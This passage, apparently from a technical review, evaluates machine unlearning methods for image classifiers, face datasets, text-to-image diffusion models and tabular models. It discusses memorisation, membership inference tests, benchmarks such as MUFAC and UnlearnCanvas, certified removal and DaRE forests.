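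They built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, with the lowest, middling and highest scores. CIFAR-10 models retrained without these sets classified 99.7, 73.6 and 23.4 per cent of them correctly. To judge the unlearning methods they used a score they call "tug-of-war",

$$\mathrm{ToW} = \prod_{S \in \{D_f,\, D_r,\, D_{\text{test}}\}} \bigl(1 - |a_u(S) - a_r(S)|\bigr),$$

where $a_u(S)$ is the unlearned model's accuracy on a set of images $S$ and $a_r(S)$ is the retrained model's. A score of 1 means that the two models are equally accurate on all three sets.

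| Method | CIFAR-10, least memorised | CIFAR-10, middling | CIFAR-10, most memorised | CIFAR-100, least memorised | CIFAR-100, middling | CIFAR-100, most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.594 |
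| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |

On the least memorised CIFAR-10 images, no unlearning method beat leaving the model unchanged, though leaving it unchanged performed very badly on the most memorised ones. Most images are barely memorised, so Naderloui and colleagues consider random forget sets too easy a test.

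By contrast, SalUn did best on the most memorised images in CIFAR-10. It sharply lowers accuracy on the forget set, which is correct only if the retrained model also misclassifies those images. Zhao and colleagues present this reversal as typical of methods that assign new labels. It did not recur on CIFAR-100, where SalUn, like the other methods, did worse as memorisation increased.

They then split the forget set by memorisation. On CIFAR-10 they left the least memorised images alone, trained further on the retain set for the middle group and used SalUn for the rest. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best of four single methods applied to the whole set at once. The exact memorisation scores would be impractical to use, since by their timings computing them takes over 900 times as long as retraining once. A substitute, the model's average confidence in the image's label over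 the course of training, takes about 17 per cent as long as one retraining on CIFAR-10 and ranks the images similarly. I find it harder to accept leaving the least memorised images alone. Doing so barely affects accuracy, but a person who asked for deletion could fairly object that their data had not been deleted.

The other factor they studied is entanglement, meaning how thoroughly the forget and retain images are mixed together in the model's features. Their score divides the spread within the two sets by the distance between them:

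$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r} \|\phi_i - \mu_r\|^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j \in D_f} \|\phi_j - \mu_f\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_f - \mu\|^2\right)}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, and $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the means over the retain set, the forget set and all the training data. On CIFAR-10, the random-label method scored 0.767 on the least entangled forget set and 0.443 on the most entangled. A plausible reason is that training a model to label one truck as a frog also affects how it classifies trucks with similar features.

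But the original model's score also fell, from 0.944 to 0.759, and entanglement cannot have caused that drop because the original model had not been altered. The more entangled sets were also more memorised, with average memorisation scores of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.39, so the experiment does not separate the effects of entanglement and memorisation. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) addresses this weakness by describing an experiment that keeps the data and the unlearning method fixed and varies only the entanglement in the model. As its title indicates, more entanglement led to more damage to what the model should keep. At least one of its three methods, RMU, comes from work on language models, so the result may not carry over directly to image classifiers.

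### Worst-case forget sets

Fan and colleagues used optimisation to search for difficult forget sets. They gave each training image a weight for belonging to the forget set, unlearned the images according to those weights, and then shifted the weights towards images that the resulting model still classified well. They repeated this about 20 times and took the images with the largest weights as the forget set.

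Models retrained without these worst-case sets correctly classified 100 per cent of the images in them, whether the sets made up 1 or 20 per cent of the training data. Their test accuracy was slightly higher than that of models retrained without random images. The chosen images are redundant, since models can learn the same thing from the rest of the training data.

"Hard" here means almost the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues mean by it. A redundant image is barely memorised, and the original model's output on it is already similar to a retrained model's. CF-k, which changes so little, came within 0.08 points of the retrained model on the worst-case set, averaged over the same four measures. Such sets are hard only if unlearning is meant to make the model fail on them, and retraining doesn't achieve that either.

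The two studies agree more closely on how the methods performed. In both, methods that assign new labels did badly on redundant images. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, a membership inference attack classified about 97 per cent of the worst-case images as unseen after random-label unlearning, compared with none for the retrained model. This would count as excellent forgetting if the only goal were to make the attack fail.

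Researchers have recently started to design methods for such cases. For example, Partohaghighi and colleagues aim their method at large or adversarially chosen deletions, where they say approximate unlearning often fails.

### Attacks tailored to each image

The attack that Hayes and colleagues tailor to each image works from a model's confidence. They take the confidence $p$ that a model gives the image's correct label, rescale it as $\log(p/(1-p))$, and fit one bell curve to the values from models that unlearned the image and another to those from models that never had it. If the model under attack gives the value $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the image is

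$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance, 1 stands for the unlearned models and 0 for the others.

Against SCRUB and the sparsity-based method, this tailored attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the standard attack. For example, if the standard attack were right 54 per cent of the time, the tailored one would be right 58 to 62 per cent of the time. The methods came out in a similar order under both attacks, so the standard attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for ranking them, but it is a poor basis for telling people that their photographs are safe.

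The averages also hide differences between individual images. Every method that Hayes and colleagues tested made some images in the forget set easier to detect than before. Images unlearn at different speeds, so a method that stops when the average looks right goes too far with some of them. If the model becomes unusually unsure about an ordinary image of a truck, that image is as easy to detect as one the model is too confident about. Some images in the retain set also became easier to detect. With NegGrad+, this happened to nearly 70 per cent of those in the class the researchers examined, probably because the method keeps training on them.

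*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found another way unlearning can expose retained images. After a network unlearned 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, its predictions usually changed less on retained images than on images it had never seen. Someone who can compare the model before and after unlearning could use this difference to work out which images are still in the training data.

Researchers still disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. Hayes and colleagues assume one with the training algorithm, similar data and enough computing power to train hundreds of networks, because they hold that privacy depends on the worst case. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) concentrates on attackers who see only a model's outputs, which is closer to what an outsider can do. Zhang and colleagues argue that signals from single images become too weak after random deletions, and that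 it makes more sense to test the forget set as a group. Group testing suits a company checking a batch of deletions, but it is less useful to a person in that batch whose photograph the model had memorised, because a group of 400 can pass while that photograph remains detectable.

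## What changes when the images show people or artistic styles?

People ask companies to delete their photographs, not to make a model forget a whole class such as "truck". One person's photographs seldom form a class of their own. In a model that estimates ages, for example, pictures of the same woman at 6, 20 and 45 belong to three different classes, each of which also contains many other people. If the company deletes her pictures, the model should still estimate ages as it did before, including hers.

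Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, raise this objection to testing methods only on the classes of CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. They add that class forgetting makes no sense for a yes-or-no task, because a model that tells smiling faces from unsmiling ones, for example, has nothing left to decide once it forgets one of the classes.

*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) tests unlearning on a face recognition model with 200 people, each a separate class, by removing one person. Methods that could keep training on the other people's photographs easily matched a model retrained without that person. Methods that had only the removed person's photographs produced models that still recognised that person fairly often.

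### MUFAC and MUCAC

MUFAC, short for Machine Unlearning for Facial Age Classifier, consists of just over 13,000 face photographs that Choi and Na collected from participants in South Korea. Each photograph is labeled with one of eight age groups and a number that identifies the person. The model learns to predict the age group, and the identity number only determines which photographs the model has to forget together. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026), Park, Shin and Woo count 1,216 people, each with 8 to 24 photographs taken at different ages.

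MUCAC works the same way with 30,000 celebrity pictures from CelebA, an older collection. Its model labels each face as male or female, old or young, and smiling or not.

In both datasets, Choi and Na keep some people out of training and testing altogether. A membership inference attack then tries to tell photographs in the forget set from photographs of these unseen people, using the size of the model's error on each. If $M$ is the attack's accuracy and $\mathrm{Acc}$ the model's accuracy on the test set, their combined score is

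$$\mathrm{NoMUS} = \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc} + (1-\lambda)\bigl(1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|\bigr),$$

with $\lambda$ set to one half. A perfect model that leaves the attacker guessing scores 1.

| Model | MUFAC test accuracy | MUFAC attack accuracy | MUFAC NoMUS | MUCAC test accuracy | MUCAC attack accuracy | MUCAC NoMUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5% | 71.4% | 0.58 | 88.5% | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| Retrained | 48.8% | 54.5% | 0.70 | 81.4% | 54.4% | 0.86 |
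| Further training on the retain set | 60.6% | 71.3% | 0.59 | 91.5% | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| CF-3 | 59.0% | 71.3% | 0.58 | 92.0% | 56.9% | 0.89 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 54.9% | 0.65 | 41.9% | 53.6% | 0.67 |
| UNSIR | 59.3% | 69.9% | 0.60 | 92.2% | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| SCRUB | 59.8% | 64.2% | 0.66 | 90.7% | 54.8% | 0.91 |
| Advanced NegGrad | 56.3% | 59.5% | 0.69 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 0.87 |

UNSIR trains the model on artificial noise that maximises its error on the forget set, then repairs the damage. It had done well at forgetting classes, but on MUFAC it lowered the attack's accuracy by only 1.5 points, while retraining lowered it by 17. SCRUB closed less than half of that gap. The best result came from Advanced NegGrad, Choi and Na's own variant of gradient ascent, which works much like NegGrad+. Choi and Na suspect that researchers had fitted the older methods to class forgetting. That is plausible,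 though the methods may instead have done poorly because settings that suited other datasets did not suit faces.

The MUCAC half of the table is less useful. The attack is only 1.3 points more accurate on the original model than on the retrained one, so there is little trace for a method to remove, or at least little that this attack can detect. NoMUS also ranks the retrained model below the original, even though the original has forgotten nothing. The score rises when the model is more accurate and when the attack is closer to guessing, but it does not measure the distance to the retrained model.

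Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, measured how far unlearned models were from a retrained one on a cleaned version of MUFAC, with about 16 per cent of the training photographs in the forget set. Their method, LoTUS, makes the model less certain about the forget set until its accuracy there matches the original model's accuracy on unseen images. With a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet, the retrained model guessed the right age group for 57 per cent of the forgotten photographs. LoTUS, SCRUB and three other methods tied, each an average of two points from the retrained model on the usual four measures. The tied methods differed widely in the full set of probabilities they gave to the age groups, with random labelling about seven times as far from the retrained model as LoTUS or SCRUB.

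With ResNet-18, every method differed from the retrained model by 10 to 16 points. The predicted probabilities were also further from the retrained model's on MUFAC than on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Spartalis and colleagues suggest that this is because the forgotten and retained faces look alike.

### Repeated requests and traces of identity

Deletion requests arrive at different times, so Park and colleagues removed CIFAR-100 classes three at a time over three rounds. One form of gradient ascent cut accuracy on the first three classes to 16 per cent, but after the second round it had risen back to 69 per cent. With SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set, accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 68 to 38 per cent over the three rounds.

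Park and colleagues' own method, SAFER, avoided both problems on CIFAR-100. It pushes the score of a forgotten image's correct label below that of some other label, which is the right target when a whole class is forgotten. They also use MUFAC, where that target is doubtful because a retrained model still gets a forgotten person's age right more than half the time.

*RULER* (2026) examines a network's internal features for traces of the people it should have forgotten. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify gender from 4,324 photographs of 158 people. Before unlearning, the trace score was 0.94 for a forget set of 1 per cent of the data and 0.73 for one of 10 per cent, where 0.5 means no trace. The network had evidently learned something about the people's identities, although classifying gender did not require it. Gradient ascent and further training on the retain set left most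 of the trace. These results come from five runs, too few for any of the differences to reach statistical significance.

Researchers disagree about whether results from such experiments apply to real face-recognition systems. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) calls MUFAC a "high-fidelity proxy for privacy-sensitive biometric systems". *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026), which tests its method on MUFAC and a version of CelebA, warns against applying its own results to such systems. The warning seems right, because a system that unlocks a door compares a new picture with a stored template and accepts it if the two are similar enough, and guessing someone's age group involves none of these steps.

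*Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) deals directly with face-recognition models and lists MUFAC among the benchmarks that test forgetting one photograph at a time. Such tests may be too easy to pass, because an attacker with a dozen pictures of the same person could combine weak evidence from all of them.

### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

The 2023 NeurIPS competition also used age prediction, but it measured forgetting much more strictly. Triantafillou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on faces from CASIA-SURF, a dataset originally built for detecting attempts to fool face recognition. The model sorted faces into ten age groups and got 96.4 per cent of the test images right. The forget set was about 2 per cent of the training images, and no person appeared in both the forget and retain sets.

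Participants never saw the photographs or the models. They sent in code, and the organisers' system ran each program 512 times, always starting from the same original model. All 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, which left 56 seconds for each.

The system used these 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones to estimate $\varepsilon$ separately for each forgotten photograph. Its attacks looked at how confident a model was in the correct age group, and told the two kinds of model apart by a single cut-off or by a range between two. Each photograph then earned

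$$\mathcal{H}(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{2^{\,n(\varepsilon)}}$$

points, where $n(\varepsilon)$ is the number of the bin that $\varepsilon$ falls into, counting from 1, and each bin is 0.5 wide. A photograph with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 earned one point, and one with an $\varepsilon$ of 2.2 earned a sixteenth of a point. The average over the forget set was the forgetting score, which the organisers then reduced for any loss of accuracy.

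Most of the leading entries first damaged the network and then repaired it by training on the retain set. One entry, Sebastian, reset 99 per cent of the weights in most layers. Another, Fanchuan, pushed the model's predictions for the forgotten faces towards giving every age group the same probability.

Triantafillou and colleagues later compared seven of the top entries with five existing methods and a simple baseline, using 1,024 models of each kind. Several entries beat all the existing methods tested. The entries had an advantage because their developers had spent weeks improving this score, although the organisers also tuned the older methods to it. The entry called Sebastian scored best on forgetting but lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

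The analysis also found that the competition's scoring had underrated Fanchuan by starting every run from one original model. This was probably because Fanchuan adds no random noise, so its 512 results were too alike to cover the range of retrained models. The ranking stayed stable under the other versions of the test, which require more computation.

Accuracy on the forget set was a poor substitute for $\varepsilon$. Several methods were about equally far from the retrained model's accuracy of 85.6 per cent but had very different forgetting scores. Many researchers rely on the accuracy gap because it takes little compute, so their rankings of methods could differ considerably from those based on $\varepsilon$.

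The forget set contained faces from only two of the ten age groups, nearly all of them from the most common one, so the results are little evidence of how well the methods forget people in the rarer groups. When Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tried the competition's methods on five datasets and two architectures in *Deep Unlearn*, the competition's best method proved less reliable. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that a test needing far more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning, unless its result carries over to new deletions.

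### Image generators and UnlearnCanvas

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits a written prompt. The usual unlearning request is for the model to stop producing something, such as nudity or the style of a living artist. A newly generated picture of a dog has no label showing whether it is in the style of Van Gogh, so a person or a program has to judge it.

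Early studies often tested a handful of targets and relied on people's impressions. An automatic classifier is useful only if it can recognise the style. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, trained a style classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. It correctly identified the style of 85.4 per cent of the collection's test images but only 56.7 per cent of the imitations by one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

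UnlearnCanvas was designed to make the judging easier. It starts with 20 photographs of each of 20 objects, such as dogs, horses and butterflies. A commercial photo-editing service redrew each photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 pictures. Because the software applied each style consistently, a classifier could recognise the style of 98 per cent of the pictures made by a generator trained on the dataset.

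To test a method, a researcher trains Stable Diffusion further on these pictures, has it unlearn one style or object, and then asks it for pictures of everything in the collection. Classifiers judge the results on three main measures:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures requested with the forgotten concept that the classifier does not recognise as that concept.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of correct pictures for other concepts of the same kind, for example other styles after the removal of Van Gogh.
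- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same for the other kind, for example objects after the removal of a style.

A separate score, FID, measures the quality of the generated pictures by comparing them as a group with real ones. The table gives the three accuracies for nine methods.

| Method | Style removed: unlearning | Other styles | Objects | Object removed: unlearning | Other objects | Styles |
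|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| FMN | 88.5% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| CA | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SEOT | 56.9% | 94.7% | 84.3% | 23.3% | 95.6% | 82.7% |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 71.3% | 90.8% | 81.7% |
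| EDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 94.0% | 48.5% |
| SHS | 95.8% | 80.4% | 43.3% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 68.0% |

ESD and UCE remove styles about equally well, but after UCE the model draws fewer than half of the requested objects recognisably. Zhang, Fan and colleagues conclude that cross-domain accuracy is harder to preserve than in-domain accuracy, which holds in 14 of the table's 18 cases. The exceptions include ESD, SalUn and EDiff when they remove a style.

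The object classifier must assign one of 20 labels to every picture, even one that shows no object. After unlearning with ESD, pictures of a forgotten object tend to become vague shapes like waves and foliage, which the classifier labels "sea" or "trees". These labels count as successful unlearning for every object except the sea, where ESD's unlearning accuracy is low.

Narrower requests did more damage to content the model was meant to keep. When ESD had to remove only dogs in the style of Van Gogh, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, but the model could then generate other objects in that style only 5 per cent of the time, and dogs in other styles 15 per cent. With deliberately altered prompts, much of the removed material came back, and every method's unlearning accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

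### Newer results on generators

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. It reports an average of 95.3 per cent over the three measures for removing objects. SalUn's average in the table above is already 94.3, so the gain looks small, but it is larger for forgetting alone, where the new method reaches 94 per cent against SalUn's 87.

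*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) changes how methods sample the starting noise, which raises unlearning accuracy on ten styles by up to 4.1 points without lowering average accuracy on the rest.

Removing a style can still damage a model's other outputs. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) shows this with a method called SDD, which it uses to remove the "Cartoon" style. The model no longer draws cartoons, but it also fails to draw a human when the prompt mentions that style, and it draws butterflies less well.

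A company would also have to handle many requests, often one after another. Zhang, Fan and colleagues removed six styles in sequence and found that styles removed earlier could return. With UCE, average accuracy on everything else fell from 81 to 29 per cent after the second request. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that models retained other content poorly over a sequence of removals, even when the first went well. It tests each removed style on 40 images, so one image changes the unlearning accuracy by 2.5 points and small differences between methods mean little. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) extends the test to 50 artists whose styles Stable Diffusion can reliably imitate.

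### Removing a concept differs from removing training images

A request to forget Van Gogh applies to a concept rather than a specific set of files. Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous number of internet pictures, and his style appears in posters, student copies and other artists' work as well as in his own paintings. Deleting every file with his name on it could therefore leave a model that still imitates him. A method can also break the link between his name and his style without changing the training data, but the model may still produce the style for a different prompt.

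Researchers seldom have a model retrained without the concept to compare with, because they would have to decide which pictures carry the concept, find them all and pay for another full training run. UnlearnCanvas avoids part of this problem because the model learns the collection's 60 styles in a short extra round of training, which researchers can repeat with some styles left out.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, did this for Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. They compared the unlearned models with the retrained ones using a distance they call FADE:

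$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log \frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log \frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a picture, and $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models assign to it. Each term measures how much less likely one model would be to produce pictures generated by the other. If the two models behave identically, FADE is zero. Calculating exact probabilities for diffusion models takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues estimate them from how well each model removes noise from the pictures.

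| Model | Monet: unlearning accuracy | Monet: FADE | Van Gogh: unlearning accuracy | Van Gogh: FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 84.4 | 0% | 108.2 |
| Another retrained model | 100% | 0.27 | 99% | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77% | 171.6 | 88% | 149.2 |

All four methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently produced images in another recognisable style. EDiff and ESD produced images with no particular style, so an observer could tell exactly what had been removed.

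The retrained models still retained something of Van Gogh's style, however. Cho and colleagues left it out of the extra training, but they started from an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on pictures from the internet. They describe the supposedly wrong style as full of browns and blues, with wavy patterns in the background, which sounds a good deal like Van Gogh. The comparison therefore tests whether a model has forgotten this collection's version of his style. An artist who wanted a generator to stop imitating them might well prefer ESD's bland pictures to the retrained model's.

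## What do tables of personal records test?

Adult, a table of US census records, has one row per person, so when someone asks for deletion, the forget set is that person's row. With image datasets, someone may first have to find other photographs of the same face or decide which pictures carry a painter's style.

Tables like Adult suit classification because one column already records something useful to predict. In Adult, that column records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a model learns to predict it from age, schooling, occupation and other attributes. Lenders and card companies keep similar tables that record whether a borrower repaid or a payment was fraudulent. Schelter (2020) argued early on in *Amnesia* that erasing such a row from the database is not enough, because a trained model often resembles "a lossy compressed version of the data".

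### Which rows are people?

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | What the model predicts | What a row describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 24 | Good or bad credit risk | A borrower |
| Adult | 48,842 | 14 | Income above $50,000 or not | A person |
| Purchase100 | 197,324 | 600 | One of 100 shopping styles | A shopper |
| Credit Card | 284,807 | 29 | Fraud or not | A payment |
| Covtype | 581,012 | 54 | Type of forest cover | A patch of land |
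| Lending Club | About 1.5 million | Varies | Status of the loan | A loan |
| HIGGS | 11,000,000 | 28 | Higgs boson or not | A simulated particle collision |

Only the first three tables have one row per person. The credit-card table has no column that identifies the cardholder, so a researcher can delete individual payments but not all of one customer's payments. Researchers use Covtype and HIGGS, which contain no data about people, to test whether a method can handle a very large number of rows.

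In several of these tables, one answer is much more common than the other. About 24 per cent of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a model that always answers "no" is right about 76 per cent of the time. In the credit-card data, about 0.2 per cent of payments are fraudulent, so the same model would be right about 99.8 per cent of the time without detecting any fraud.

The rows that people ask to have deleted may also differ from the random rows that researchers usually remove. Mercuri and colleagues, several of whom worked at the British bank NatWest, point out that people may be more likely to ask for deletion once they know a model's decision about them. A lender might therefore get more requests from people it turned down.

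### Removing a row from a linear model

Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no questions, turns the weighted sum of a row's columns into a probability. Training a linear model finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\,\|w\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a row, $y_i$ its correct answer and $\ell$ the model's error on it. The last term, with a strength $\lambda$ that the developer chooses, keeps the weights small.

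This loss is convex, which here means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, $w^*$. Deleting row $n$ changes the loss slightly, to $L(w; D')$, and the retrained model is the lowest point of this new loss. The task is to get from $w^*$ to the new lowest point without training again.

At $w^*$ the slope of the old loss is zero. The new loss lacks row $n$'s share, so its slope there is $-\Delta$, where

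$$\Delta = \lambda w^* + \nabla \ell\bigl((w^*)^\top x_n, y_n\bigr).$$

Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the new loss at $w^*$, which gives the rate at which the slope changes in each direction. Near $w^*$,

$$\nabla L(w; D') \approx -\Delta + H\,(w - w^*).$$

At the bottom of the new bowl the slope is zero, and solving for $w$ gives the unlearned weights:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

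This is a single step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding a minimum, and *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* builds its procedure on it. The step lands exactly on the retrained weights if the model minimises squared errors, because the loss is then quadratic, but it misses slightly with logistic regression. If no row is longer than 1 as a vector, the slope left after the step is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, so ten times as many rows make this limit about ten times smaller.

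The calculation suits tables because they have few columns. $H$ needs one row and one column for each weight. Adult has 107 columns once each occupation and other category gets its own yes-or-no column, so $H$ contains about 11,000 numbers. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, $H$ would contain about 120 trillion. A deep network's loss also isn't convex, or bowl-shaped, so the proof would fail even on a computer that could hold the matrix. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) notes that efficient methods with guarantees are still lacking for non-convex losses.

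### What certified removal promises

Even a tiny error in the weights can reveal that a person's record was in the data. Suppose only one person in the table has a certain occupation. A model trained without that person would have a weight of zero for that occupation. If the Newton step leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who can read the weights can tell that the data included someone with that occupation.

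Certified removal hides such leftovers in noise. During the original training, the developer adds a random term $b^\top w$ to the loss, which shifts all the weights a little. An observer can't then tell whether a small deviation comes from the deleted row or from the noise. The procedure guarantees $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-closeness, in the sense defined for approximate unlearning, to a model retrained with the same kind of noise.

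The noise covers only a limited amount of error. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the slopes left over from all deletions may add up to at most

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, this budget is about $0.23\sigma$. For each deletion, the algorithm adds an upper bound on the error to a running total, and it retrains from scratch when the total exceeds the budget. More noise allows more deletions before retraining but makes the model less accurate.

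The experiments in *Certified Data Removal* used images and film reviews, not tables. On one set of photographs, allowing more than 10,000 deletions before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. For a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, one deletion took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training. Deleting oddly shaped digits changed the weights most. Similarly, deleting an unusual person's record from a table would probably use up more of the budget for deletions before retraining than deleting a typical one.

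The theory is weaker for tables with many columns relative to rows, such as one with thousands of measurements on a few hundred patients. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, extend it to such tables with a procedure that takes one or two Newton steps.

### Removing a row from a decision tree

A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as "more than 12 years of schooling?", until each reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Newton steps don't work on trees because trees have no smooth loss, but a developer can often update a tree exactly because the training algorithm chooses the questions by counting records.

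At each branching point, or node, the training algorithm looks for the question that best separates the two answers. A common measure is the Gini index. Suppose a question sends a share $s$ of the node's rows to the left and the rest to the right, and the correct answer is "yes" for a share $p$ of the left group and a share $q$ of the right group. The index is then

$$G = 2s\,p(1-p) + 2(1-s)\,q(1-q).$$

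Lower is better, and zero means that each group contains only one answer.

*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduces DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, which store the row counts needed to calculate this index for several possible questions at every node. To delete a person, the algorithm follows that person's path down each tree, subtracts one from the relevant counts and recalculates the scores. If the chosen question is still the best, it moves on to the next node. Otherwise, it rebuilds the branch below that node from the rows stored at its leaves.

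In an invented example, a decision tree node holds 100 people, 40 of them high earners. Splitting on schooling gives one group of 50 with 10 high earners and another of 50 with 30, for a Gini index of 0.400. Splitting on age gives 40 people with 7 high earners and 60 with 33, for an index of 0.413. The tree uses schooling because its index is lower. Then three low earners ask for deletion, all from both the less-schooled and the older group. After the first deletion, the index is 0.403 for schooling and 0.410 for age, so the algorithm only updates its counts. After the third, schooling scores 0.410 and age 0.406. Age is now the better split, so the algorithm has to rebuild the branch.

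To reduce the work further, the algorithm considers only a few random thresholds for each column, and 5 to 25 are usually enough. It can also choose the questions in the top layers at random, because rebuilding those layers involves the most rows and a random question seldom has to change.

Brophy and Lowd prove that, after deletion, the forest has exactly the same distribution as one trained by their algorithm without the deleted rows. A membership inference attack therefore can't do better on it than on a retrained forest, so the datasets are mainly useful for measuring time, memory and accuracy. They used 13 real tables, including Adult, Credit Card and HIGGS, and one artificial table. Each speed-up below is the number of rows that a DaRE forest can delete in the time it takes to retrain once, averaged over the 14 tables with a geometric mean.

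| Version of DaRE | Random rows | Rows chosen to force more rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| No random questions | 257 | 52 |
| Random top layers, 0.1% tolerance for extra error | 366 | 79 |
| Random top layers, 1% tolerance for extra error | 1,272 | 263 |

The means range from 6 to 12,232 for random rows in the first version. On HIGGS, retraining took 1.3 hours, while a version with random top layers took 0.283 seconds per deletion and raised the test error by only 0.5 per cent.

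The stored counts take up memory. A DaRE forest occupied 252 megabytes on Adult, compared with 18 megabytes for an ordinary forest, and about 44 gigabytes on HIGGS, compared with 1.3 gigabytes. The developer must also keep the training table, which is hard to avoid in general because *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* cites a 2025 proof that exact unlearning can require storing the whole dataset, even for linear classifiers.

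HedgeCut, a 2021 method that Schelter helped to develop, avoids keeping the table. It builds extremely randomised trees, choosing their questions with more chance and less searching. During training, it identifies the questions that a few deletions could change and builds the alternative branches in advance. When a deletion does change a question, the program switches to the alternative branch. On five tables of privacy-sensitive data, a deletion took about 100 microseconds. However, Brophy and Lowd point out that HedgeCut works only for this type of tree and assumes that very few rows will ever need deleting.

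### Does speed matter if retraining takes minutes?

A 250-fold speed-up is less impressive if retraining is quick anyway, and the same objection applies to small graphs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) concede in *Learning to Unlearn* that retraining is often preferred for simple models on small datasets.

A larger table doesn't necessarily change this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning*, chose 1.5 million loans from Lending Club, an American lending company, as a more realistic test than Adult. They trained a five-layer network to predict each loan's status. Their method adds noise to the loans to be forgotten and trains the network further on those and some of the others, guided by a second network that has trained briefly on the retain set. It removed random loans in 42 seconds, compared with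 216 for retraining, and all loans with one status in 43 seconds, compared with 244, saving about three minutes in each case.

The Lending Club test was also a weak test of forgetting. In the experiment with random loans, the retrained network correctly predicted 70.0 per cent of the forgotten loans and 70.3 per cent of those it had trained on. It had evidently memorised few individual loans, so any trace that an unlearning method failed to remove would hardly affect accuracy.

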